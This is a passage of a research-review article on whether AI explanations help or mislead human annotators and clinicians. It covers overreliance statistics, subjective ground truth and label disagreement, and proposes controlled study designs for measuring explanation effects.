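Si and colleagues also had another group of crowdworkers read two paragraphs generated by GPT-3.5, one with arguments that the claim was true and one with arguments that it was false.

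| | Unaided | One-sided explanation | Two-sided explanation | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the one-sided explanation was right | 61% | 87% | 73% | 79% |
| Accuracy where it was wrong | 49% | 35% | 56% | 54% |

Compared with a one-sided explanation, showing both sides gained 21 points where the model would have been wrong and lost 14 where it would have been right. If r is the share of claims on which the model is right, the two formats are equally good when

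14r = 21(1 − r),

which gives r = 60%. The model was right on 78% of the claims, so people did better overall with one side. A project that shows explanations only for disputed items might be better off with two, because a model may well be right on fewer than 60% of those.

The two-sided format also worked partly because the model wrote weak arguments for false claims. In 27% of the written comments about these explanations, participants said that both paragraphs supported the same answer, so they chose it. For example, one false claim was that the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had sold for over a hundred thousand dollars. Participants noticed that even the paragraph defending the claim referred to more than one sled. A model that wrote better arguments for false claims would give readers fewer such clues.

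### Can the reader check the explanation?

Contradictions were also the main way people caught wrong one-sided explanations in this experiment. One claim stated that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. When people reached the right answer despite a wrong explanation, about 41% of their comments mentioned such a contradiction.

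Many readers miss even plain contradictions. Three of the twelve wrong explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues contradicted themselves. In one, the assistant answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. The researchers did not plant these contradictions, so the three questions may also have been easier for other reasons.

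Sources helped more reliably than explanations. When the assistant gave links but no explanation, people followed its right answers more often and its wrong answers less often than when it gave neither, and their overall accuracy rose from 44.5% to 52.6%. With both sources and an explanation, accuracy was 51.5%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened at least one link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open any, though those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with.

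Annotators have an advantage here because they can check an explanation's evidence against the sentence in front of them. In the review sentence about the battery and the charger, anyone can see that the word "lucky" is there. This protects against invented evidence, but the hard part is deciding whether the word is sincere, which annotators cannot look up.

A study of doctors shows how cited sources can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer medical questions, first alone and then with an answer from a model that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians also rated whether each citation supported the model's answer. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 110 decisions, and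 a right answer to a wrong one in 23.

When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians whom the answer had already persuaded may have judged its citations more generously, although they were instructed to judge the two separately.

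Physicians also rejected the model's answer when it was right. In 171 decisions they were wrong at first and the model was right, and in 61 of these they did not adopt its answer. They gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one in only 17 decisions. Based on the counts that Chanda and colleagues report, the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians would therefore have been more accurate if they had copied all of its answers, including the wrong ones.

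### Does expertise protect people?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared how explanations affected lay people and doctors. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An image classifier gave a prediction for each photograph, always getting ten right and two wrong. For some participants, GPT-4V added an explanation in plain language.

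When the classifier's prediction was right, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and the prediction with an explanation raised it by 13.4. When the prediction was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with an explanation. The explanations thus strengthened the prediction's effect whether it was right or wrong. Overall, accuracy rose more with explanations (7.7 points) than with the prediction alone (4.8 points) because the classifier was right five times out of six.

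The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered little to lay people. When the prediction was right, written explanations helped them more than heat maps or sets of similar images did, most clearly when dermatologists had judged the explanations to be poor.

The experiment also included 153 primary care doctors, who had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation, a difference that was not significant, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Unlike the lay people, the doctors did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu attributes this to doctors already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI's reasons against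 it, whereas lay people use those reasons to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the results are only weak evidence for it. Without help, the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, so they had few right answers that a wrong explanation could change. The lay people started at about 70% accuracy on a task with two options. Almost everyone is an expert on common sense, but that expertise did not protect the raters in the experiment by Palta and colleagues.

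In both groups, people who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis did worse when that suggestion was wrong than people who made a diagnosis first. This supports the two-pass order of the Minnesota experiment. But the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered alone first, and a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer still changed many of their minds.

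### When explanations improve accuracy

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) make the best case for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group had no help. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

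Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists without help, and 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists who saw only a diagnosis. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, those who saw the reasoning repeated it about 30% of the time, roughly as often as those who saw only a diagnosis (25% to 31%). Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were much more likely to repeat the model's first choice when it was wrong (63% to 80%).

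Part of the benefit may come from more accurate diagnoses rather than from the reasoning shown with them. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases that all three formats got right or all three got wrong, but this excluded some of the cases where help could have mattered most.

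Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning repeated the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, so the reasoning probably helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct ones. This explanation fits the figures better than the paper's conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The explanations that helped in these studies therefore do not seem to have worked by exposing the model's mistakes. What mattered more was how often the model was right. Let G be the gain in accuracy on items where the model is right, and L the loss on items where it is wrong. If the model is right on a share r of the items, then

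change in accuracy = r × G − (1 − r) × L,

and people become more accurate if r is greater than L / (G + L). The table applies this to the experiments that report enough detail. (The figures for the physicians follow from the counts of right and wrong answers.)

| Comparison | Gain where the model is right | Loss where it is wrong | Model must be right on more than | Model was right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
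| Si and colleagues: explanation or no help | 26 points | 14 points | 35% | 78% |
| Chanda and colleagues: answer with citations or no help | 16 points | 18 points | 53% | 87.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people: explanation or no help | 13 points | 21 points | 61% | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people: explanation or prediction alone | 5 points | 6 points | 58% | 83% |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation or answer alone | 11 points | 5 points | 29% | 50% |

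In every row, the model was right often enough for accuracy to rise, so the same experiment can support both a warning that people follow wrong explanations and a recommendation to use explanations. The thresholds are rough, since people might trust a model less once they noticed it was often wrong.

The last column covers all the items in each experiment, but annotators mostly need help with the hard ones. Models also tend to make mistakes on items that people find hard. Without help, the crowdworkers in the fact-checking study were right on 61% of the claims that the model got right and 49% of those it got wrong. For the physicians, the figures were 73% and 52%.

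A model's overall accuracy therefore probably overstates how useful it is for settling disagreements. In 219 of the physicians' decisions, either the physician or the model was right at first, but not both. The model was right in 171 of these (78%), compared with 87.5% of all decisions. That is still far above the break-even point of 50%. But these were exam questions with a single best answer, where access to medical textbooks gives a model an advantage it doesn't have when two fluent speakers disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic.

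## What counts as correct when the task is subjective?

Unlike medical exam questions, many labelling tasks have no answer key. Suppose 60% of readers hear sarcasm in the review "Delivery took only three weeks" and call it negative, while 40% take it as a plain report and call it neutral. Whether the 40% are wrong and what a rise in kappa means both depend on what the label should record: what the reviewer meant, what an expert would decide, what the project's written rules (its codebook) require, or how people in general read the sentence.

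### What the writer meant

Some subjective labels can be checked against a fact. A reviewer knows whether she was being sarcastic, and researchers can ask her. For *iSarcasm* (2019), a dataset of tweets, people said whether their own tweets were sarcastic. Three other people then labelled the tweets in the test set.

| | Readers' majority: sarcastic | Readers' majority: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
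| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were not meant that way. Their majority label was right for 83% of the tweets, barely better than the 81% they would have scored by calling every tweet "not sarcastic".

Kappa between pairs of readers was only 0.36 to 0.39. If reading an explanation had led the dissenter to switch labels whenever one reader disagreed with the other two, kappa would have risen to 1, but the majority would still have missed the same 26 sarcastic tweets.

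The gap is at least as large for emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 social media users, who marked the emotions they had expressed in each from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Kappa between their majority label and the writer's own ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the writer averaged an F1 score of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for those who differed on at least two of these.

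Language models scored 0.40, so their explanations might bring annotators closer to what writers meant. However, the models' labels were no more precise than those of the similar annotators, with about 38% correct in each case. The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions that writers had reported (50% against 29%).

Outsiders can also all err in the same direction. For *CAREBench* (2026), people wrote about their own experiences and reported how they had felt. Five outsiders then judged each story in a set of 500. Overall, the outsiders assigned fewer emotions than the writers did and rated the negative ones as slightly less intense.

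The writer is not always the right authority, though. Li's participants labelled their own posts up to a year after writing them, and may have misremembered some of their feelings. Other projects need to know how a text affects its readers. A post can frighten people whatever its author intended, and Li and colleagues accept outside judgements as appropriate for toxicity and hate speech.

### What an expert decides

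Researchers who cannot ask the writer often ask an expert. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, object to treating experts as oracles who are always right or as sensors that record what is there. Experts contradict each other, and a radiologist may assess the same image differently on two occasions.

The available labels also limit what an expert can express. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a popular dataset that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its creators put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and the data no longer show which ones these were. An expert who is unsure about the delivery review but has to choose between "negative" and "neutral" leaves an equally misleading record.

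Whether AI assistance appears to work can depend on the choice of expert standard. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people labelled 50 medical images with and without AI. The improvement with AI was strong when measured against the dataset's original labels, but smaller and less consistent when measured against an independent radiologist standard. Without AI, people's answers were 60.4% correct by the original labels and 78.4% correct by the independent standard.

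Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. That is good advice for studies of explanations, because if explanations bring annotators closer to one expert panel but not another, the annotators may only have picked up the first panel's habits.

Experts also need to know about the specific thing the label depends on. A lawyer knows more than most people about which Instagram posts count as advertising, but it is less clear who would be an expert on whether a stranger was annoyed about a parcel.

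### One rule or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should decide in advance whether they want annotators' own opinions. In prescriptive labelling, everyone applies the one rule set out in the guidelines. A social media company needs such labels to train a model that enforces its content policy. In descriptive labelling, annotators record their own views, as in a survey.

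To show the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

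Detailed guidelines made people agree far more often, without any help from a model, but a short definition did not. People given the short definition disagreed about much the same tweets as those who gave their personal views, so they had probably relied on their own opinions.

In prescriptive labelling, the correct label is the one that follows from the codebook. If annotators must judge only the literal wording, "Delivery took only three weeks" is neutral, and the 60% who chose "negative" are wrong even if they understood the reviewer. Disagreement means that someone misapplied the codebook or that it has a gap, so convergence is a reasonable aim. But Röttger and colleagues report only agreement, and their kappa of 0.78 doesn't measure how often people applied the codebook correctly.

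A codebook may also permit more than one answer. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) examines decisions that have to follow written rules. A language model classified about 80% of the decisions counted as false negatives as defensible under those rules. These classifications may reflect the model's own preferences, but they correlated fairly well (0.66) with independent human checks.

Descriptive labelling has no single correct label for annotators to converge on. Röttger and colleagues write that kappa can at best measure how subjective such a task is, not how good the annotators or the dataset are. If a researcher wants to know how opinions differ and an explanation makes them more alike, the higher kappa is a sign that data on those differences has been lost.

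ReasonScaffold does not fit clearly into either approach. Its annotators received common definitions and examples, which suggests prescriptive labelling. But Sudheendra and Srivastava write that annotators "may reasonably disagree" about these tasks, and that they want more consistency "while still preserving diverse perspectives". A kappa of 0.98 could be a success if the labels were meant to follow the definitions, though someone would have to check the labels against the definitions. If the aim was to preserve diverse perspectives, it means that hardly any diversity was left.

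### When disagreement is the data

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as noise and removed it by majority vote. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Aroyo and Welty challenged this practice by arguing that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the items. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later had 50 crowdworkers relabel each of nearly 500 pairs of sentences. If the disagreements had been careless mistakes, that many ratings should have revealed one clearly preferred label for each pair, but people remained divided on many pairs.

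Plank (2022) points out in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that minimising disagreement improves data only if there is a single truth to find. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) propose "data perspectivism", which keeps annotators' different views in the data. Majority votes can discard the labels of the people who know most about an item. For example, Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely than Black annotators to rate African American English as toxic. In a mostly non-Black group, the majority label would hide that difference.

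On this view, the correct label for the delivery review is a distribution of 60% negative, 40% neutral and 0% positive. If the annotators then read an explanation that points out the sarcastic "only", and all of them choose "negative", the recorded distribution becomes 100% negative.

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition in which models predict how people's labels are distributed. One of its measures, the Manhattan distance, adds up the differences between two distributions. For the review, it is

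|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| + |0 − 0| = 0.8,

on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no label in common. The competition uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered labels, which multiplies the share of labels that would have to move by how far they would have to go. Here 40% of the labels have moved one step, from neutral to negative, so the distance is 0.4.

Other measures would not reveal the problem. Suppose a dataset has 100 sentences. Everyone calls 40 negative and 40 neutral, and the remaining 20 divide people 60 to 40, like the delivery review. A large group of annotators labels them before and after reading explanations that argue for "negative" on all 20.

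| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Majority-vote accuracy, if "negative" is the gold label for the 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Average annotator's accuracy, if "negative" is the gold label | 92% | 100% |
| Average annotator's accuracy, if "neutral" is the gold label | 88% | 80% |
| Manhattan distance from the true distribution on the 20 | 0 | 0.8 |

The explanations either helped or did no harm on the first three measures. But the last row shows that the dataset no longer includes the opinion that two in five readers hold about these sentences.

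Adding annotators does not fix this. Five unaided people chosen at random would miss the true distribution for such a sentence by 0.33 on average, because five is a small sample. With 100 people, the average distance falls to about 0.08. If everyone follows the explanation, the distance stays at 0.8 however many people take part. Small groups are a problem for descriptive labelling with or without explanations. For example, four annotators per item, as in the Minnesota experiment, cannot produce a 60/40 split.

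The 40% may have missed the sarcasm. If they would all recognise it once someone pointed it out, the new distribution is arguably a better record of what people think on reflection. But a company that wants to know how shoppers will react to the review needs the original distribution, because shoppers won't see an explanation.

Some language models may also be poor guides to sentences that people disagree about. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested models on five datasets and found that training them to reason towards answers a computer can verify made them significantly worse at predicting disagreement on the items where people differed most. These models were better at predicting the majority's label than the proportion of people who chose each label. Step-by-step explanations from such a model may therefore present the majority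 reading as the only sensible one.

### Telling mistakes from different readings

Annotators sometimes disagree because someone clicked the wrong button, lost concentration or misunderstood the instructions. Nobody would want to preserve these errors as perspectives, but researchers can't identify them from the labels alone.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng et al., 2024) tried to separate labelling errors from legitimate disagreement by asking annotators to review their own reasons. Four people judged 500 pairs of statements, deciding whether the second statement followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose several labels and gave a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons for each pair, including their own, with names removed, and said whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if none of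 the people who chose it still accepted their own reason for it.

Four annotators read that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and judged whether it followed that they can cost as much as $5. One said yes and another said the text contradicted this, but both later rejected their own reasons. The other two answered that the text gave only the lowest price and left the highest open, and they stood by this.

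By this test, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the items (about 15%) were errors. Removing the reasons that their own writers rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. The remaining items still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average, so much of the disagreement was not error, at least on these items, which the researchers had drawn from a set known to divide people. When they instead kept only the reasons that most other annotators accepted, alpha rose to 0.69, but this is a weaker test of error because it can remove a minority's considered view.

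The method shares a weakness with ReasonScaffold. Annotators reviewed their labels after reading other people's reasons, so some may have changed their minds rather than corrected a mistake, though those reasons often supported different labels.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the distinction into a formula. The label that annotator i believes is right for item j depends on

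μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ,

where μⱼ is the reading that people share and δᵢⱼ is the lasting difference in how this annotator reads the item. The label she actually gives also depends on the item's difficulty, her general habits and passing lapses, such as those due to tiredness. An explanation can raise kappa by preventing lapses, which makes labels more accurate on any standard. It can also raise kappa by shrinking δ, which improves the labels only if everyone is supposed to share one reading.

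Chew and colleagues applied this idea to the VariErr data. On ambiguous items, annotators had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus label, but about a third lower odds of later rejecting their own label. This suggests that many apparent errors on those items were readings their authors would defend. (The first result is partly built in, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels.)

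They also propose a test for whether a task has one shared truth. If the same items cause trouble for everyone, a single truth is plausible. If certain people consistently accept each other's reasons and reject everyone else's, the task probably has several legitimate readings. Four annotators are very few for such a test.

Other methods, such as *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), do not need written reasons. *NUTMEG* uses information about annotators' backgrounds to estimate a separate true label for each group, as well as how careful each annotator is. In simulations with a majority and a minority group, its estimates of carefulness had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one truth for everyone and so can mistake people with a minority opinion for careless workers. But the simulations favoured *NUTMEG* because they shared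 its assumption that everyone in a group has the same opinion. If all annotators read the same explanation first, the differences between groups may disappear before any such method can detect them.

An annotator's own habits can also help identify slips. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, treats votes that are unusual for the person who cast them as the most likely slips. Researchers should also check for missing labels. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator chose a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and many of the blanks looked like disagreement with the other annotators.

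### Gold standards that contain the explanation

Sudheendra and Srivastava write that in dataset creation "human interpretation ultimately defines the ground truth". If so, an explanation that changes how people interpret a sentence also changes the standard for judging their labels. A study that takes its gold standard from people who have read the explanations is therefore circular.

In the earlier example, two annotators labelled 500 sentences and settled 54 of their 60 disagreements after reading explanations. Suppose a researcher uses their final labels as the gold standard, picking either annotator's label for the six sentences still in dispute. Their average accuracy against this standard rises from 94.0% to 99.4%, whether or not the explanations made their labels more correct.

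| Disagreements settled correctly | Real change in accuracy | Change against the circular standard |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 54 | +2.6 points | +5.4 points |
| 27 of 54 | 0 | +5.4 points |
| 14 of 54 | −2.6 points | +5.4 points |

The circular standard always gives the highest accuracy that the annotators' agreement allows, so it adds nothing to percent agreement.

Medical researchers have names for this problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes incorporation bias, in which the test under study helps determine the reference diagnosis and so appears more accurate than it is. A related problem, diagnostic review bias, arises when the person making the reference diagnosis knows the test result and may search harder for signs that confirm it. An expert who reads a model's explanation before setting the gold label is in the same position, even if she makes up her own mind. The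 same objection applies to the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which the model scored higher on labels it had influenced.

Labels that annotators assigned before seeing the explanations avoid this circularity. They may contain many mistakes, so they are not automatically a gold standard for what writers meant or what a codebook requires. But if the aim is to record how people read the utterances unaided, ReasonScaffold's first pass, with a kappa of 0.76, is the better dataset.

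## How can a study tell better labels from shared error?

If researchers keep the labels from an unassisted first pass, they can see which ones changed after annotators read the explanations and ask experts whether the changes were right. To learn why the labels changed, researchers also need comparison groups. Each part of the design below addresses a different possible reason for a rise in agreement or accuracy.

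| Part of the design | Rival account that it tests | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted labels first | The annotators already differed before they saw any explanation | Labelling studies |
| A group that relabels without explanations | A second look or more practice changed the labels | Studies of how people revise answers |
| A group that reads irrelevant text | Any text would have made annotators slow down and think again | Experiments on other tasks |
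| A group that sees only the model's label | Annotators worked out the model's label and ignored its reasons | Labelling and other decisions |
| Explanations for right and for wrong labels | Annotators follow any argument, good or bad | Trivia and common-sense questions |
| Common and different explanations for the same item | Each annotator improved separately, whatever text the others read | Proposal |
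| Blind adjudication | The model influenced the gold standard | Labelling studies |

### A second look without explanations

After the first pass, researchers should randomly assign annotators to review their labels either with explanations, as in ReasonScaffold, or without them.

The second group matters because people improve when they reconsider. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers answer questions and then review an earlier answer, their own or another person's. In one task, they read film reviews and estimated the rating from 1 to 10. In another, they matched an answer to a maths question with the reasoning behind it.

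| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Film ratings: Krippendorff's alpha | 0.819 | 0.892 |
| Film ratings: mean squared error | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| Maths reasoning: Krippendorff's alpha | 0.685 | 0.731 |
| Maths reasoning: average accuracy | 83% | 88% |

Both agreement and accuracy rose without any explanation from a model. Based on the rise in alpha, about 40% of the disagreement disappeared in the first task and 15% in the second. The Minnesota experiment's estimates were 92% for sentiment and 44% for opinion detection, so a second look could account for part of the Minnesota rise, though probably not most of it. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the second-pass alphas include labels from people who had seen someone else's answer.

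People also change their labels for no obvious reason. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label the same 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four tasks, and earlier annotators had disagreed on them. On average, the crowdworkers repeated their own label 74% of the time, and only 69% for sentiment.

A careful reader may still label the same text differently on a second reading. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, studied short descriptions of grants to US universities, which readers classified as research, not research or unclear. One reader classified 150 of the descriptions again some weeks later and gave 75% of them the same label. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function. Months later, the expert put the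 boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels.

Inconsistency alone can settle disputes. Suppose two annotators disagree about an item with two possible labels, and each would repeat her own label 74% of the time. If they label it again from scratch, the probability that exactly one of them switches is 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 38%, and they then agree. A study that relabelled only disputed items would see more than a third of its disagreements vanish without any help. Some agreed items would turn into disputes in the same way, so the second pass has to include those too. (Annotators who can see their first labels will probably change fewer.)

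Self-consistency also sets a limit on how much independent annotators can agree. If one annotator gives an item label k with probability aₖ and another does so with probability bₖ, they agree with probability Σaₖbₖ. Each agrees with herself on a later occasion with probability Σaₖ² or Σbₖ². Since (aₖ − bₖ)² is never negative,

Σaₖbₖ ≤ ½(Σaₖ² + Σbₖ²).

Two people who work separately cannot, on average, agree with each other more than they agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues found 67% agreement between people, below the 74% agreement of people with themselves. If annotators with explanations agree with each other more than unassisted annotators agree with themselves, something they have in common is making their labels alike. It could be a clearer idea of the task or a shared mistake.

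*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) gives an example of this pattern. Three annotators scored 250 texts, and no two annotators' scores had a correlation above 0.24. When two of them scored the texts again, their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than the correlation between either annotator's own first and second scores.

The groups should also work to the same schedule. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and 33 points lower for tweets labelled more than a day apart. The later batches were more spread out, possibly because the annotators were students with coursework to do, so the time gap itself may not have caused the drop in agreement. But the drop is larger than the 22-point rise that Sudheendra and Srivastava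 observed for sentiment.

There is no standard interval between passes. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers in a large archive of language research that reported annotators' agreement with themselves, and 15 of those gave too little detail to work out the interval. Most of the others repeated items within the same session, when people may remember their answers. Two weeks is a reasonable choice, provided both groups wait the same amount of time.

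The relabelling group also controls for practice. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies how people's competence develops by comparing their labels for the same texts before and after a period of annotation work. Both groups in the proposed design get the same practice, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

### Irrelevant text and bare labels

An annotator who sees an explanation may improve only because she reads the sentence more slowly. A study can test this by having a third group review its labels alongside text of the same length with no useful reasons, such as a restatement of the sentence and the label definitions.

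*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones in an experiment on when people should start claiming US Social Security benefits. The 189 participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. A third also received useful explanations, a third received empty ones and the rest received none. On later cases without help, people who had read empty explanations did no better than those who had read none. Those who had read useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, yet participants rated the two kinds as equally satisfying. A labelling study therefore should not rely on annotators' opinions of the explanations.

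A fourth group sees only the model's label. If its labels change in the same way as those of the group that sees explanations, the explanations probably added little. Lane and colleagues used this comparison for grant proposals. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study, found that people followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations when there was no explanation, 62.5% when the explanation listed the features behind the recommendation, and 70.9% when it described predicted outcomes.

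Whether people benefit can also depend on the type of explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), when the AI was wrong, explanations that pointed to features made people less accurate than they were without AI, but explanations that showed similar examples did not. The texts in ReasonScaffold combined examples with an analysis of cues, so a larger study could test the two parts separately.

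ReasonScaffold withheld the model's label, so researchers should also check whether annotators could have inferred it from the explanations. A few people who take no other part in the study can read them and guess which label the model favoured. If they are nearly always right, withholding the label achieved little.

### Right and wrong explanations

Ordinary explanations are right more often than wrong, so annotators who accept all of them may still become more accurate. To test whether annotators evaluate the explanations, researchers can have the model generate arguments for the right label on some randomly chosen items and for a wrong label on others, as Kim and colleagues and Palta and colleagues did for questions with known answers. Annotators who weigh the arguments should accept those for right labels much more often than those for wrong ones.

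This test requires items that already have a gold label, such as reviews with star ratings. A model told to defend a wrong label may argue differently from one that has made a mistake, so the test should include some items that the model got wrong without being told to. Labels influenced by deliberately wrong explanations must not end up in the finished dataset, which is another reason to keep the unassisted labels.

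### The same text or different texts

Researchers can test directly whether reading the same explanation makes annotators' labels more alike by writing two explanations for each item and giving the item to four annotators. Two annotators read the first explanation and two read the second. Of the six possible pairs of annotators, two pairs have read the same explanation and four have not, so researchers can compare agreement between the two kinds of pair on the same item.

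Suppose pairs of annotators agreed on 88% of items before seeing explanations. Afterwards, pairs who read the same text agree on 97%, and pairs who read different texts agree on 90%. Seven points of the nine-point increase among same-text pairs therefore depended on sharing a text, and two did not. If agreement rises only among pairs who read the same text, the text is the cause of the rise.

The result also depends on how the two explanations differ. If both support "negative" but are based on different cues, annotators may still converge because they infer the same label. The explanations should therefore support opposite labels on some items. If annotators then agree less than they did unassisted, each explanation is pulling them towards the label it supports.

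Researchers should also compare the accuracy of the two kinds of pair. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of ambiguous videos, annotators who saw the same suggestions agreed more with each other but came no closer to the consensus of six annotators. That consensus was a flawed standard because it included the annotations being tested.

### Blind adjudication

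For items without a checkable fact, experts have to supply the gold labels, and they should do so without knowing what the model wrote or how the annotators responded. A full procedure would be as follows:

1. Choose at least two experts who did not label the data and have not read the explanations.
2. Give them the items in random order, with the codebook and any context that the annotators had.
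3. Mix disputed items with undisputed ones, so that the experts cannot tell which caused trouble.
4. Have each expert choose a label separately, with "unclear" as an option.
5. Let them discuss the items on which they differ, record their reasons and keep their first labels.

Experts should choose a label instead of approving a proposed one. Beck and colleagues found that people who check suggestions can miss errors, and Yang and colleagues showed that repeated approvals may fail to expose a shared bias.

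Published studies follow parts of this procedure. For *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), two people judged 62 items on which two AI judges had disagreed. Neither person knew the AI judges' verdicts, which model had written each answer or what the other person had decided. One person sided with the first AI judge on 51.6% of the items and the other did so on 53.2%, so neither AI judge was clearly better on the disputed items.

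In *Automate or Assist?* (2024), lawyers read passages from US death-penalty trials that a human annotator and a model had labelled differently. They knew that the labels differed, but not which came from the model. They agreed with the model on 57% of the disputed passages about emotions, but on only 10% of those about hypersexualization. An average over both themes would hide that following the model improves the labels for emotions and seriously damages those for hypersexualization.

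Koomullil's three readers first labelled the descriptions separately, without seeing any model's output. They then met to settle the 152 descriptions on which they had disagreed about whether a grant was for research. They could see their earlier labels, in an order that hid who had given each one. Their final decision matched the majority of those labels on 99 descriptions and went against it on 53, so a simple vote would have given a different gold label for those 53. But they did not reopen the 499 descriptions on which they had agreed, so any mistake that all three made on those remains in the gold standard.

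The rule for doubtful cases can also bias the result. In *WhoSaidIt*, a senior expert kept the annotator's original label unless there was clear evidence against it. This is sensible for maintaining a dataset, but in an experiment on explanations the original label is the unassisted one, so the same rule would make changes look wrong more often than they are.

### Why disputed items come first

Experts do not have to label everything. If an annotator gives an item the same label before and after reading an explanation, her accuracy on it has not changed, whatever the right label is. The change in accuracy is therefore

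(changes from wrong to right − changes from right to wrong) / all labels.

In the example with 500 sentences, experts need to label only the 54 on which an annotator changed her label.

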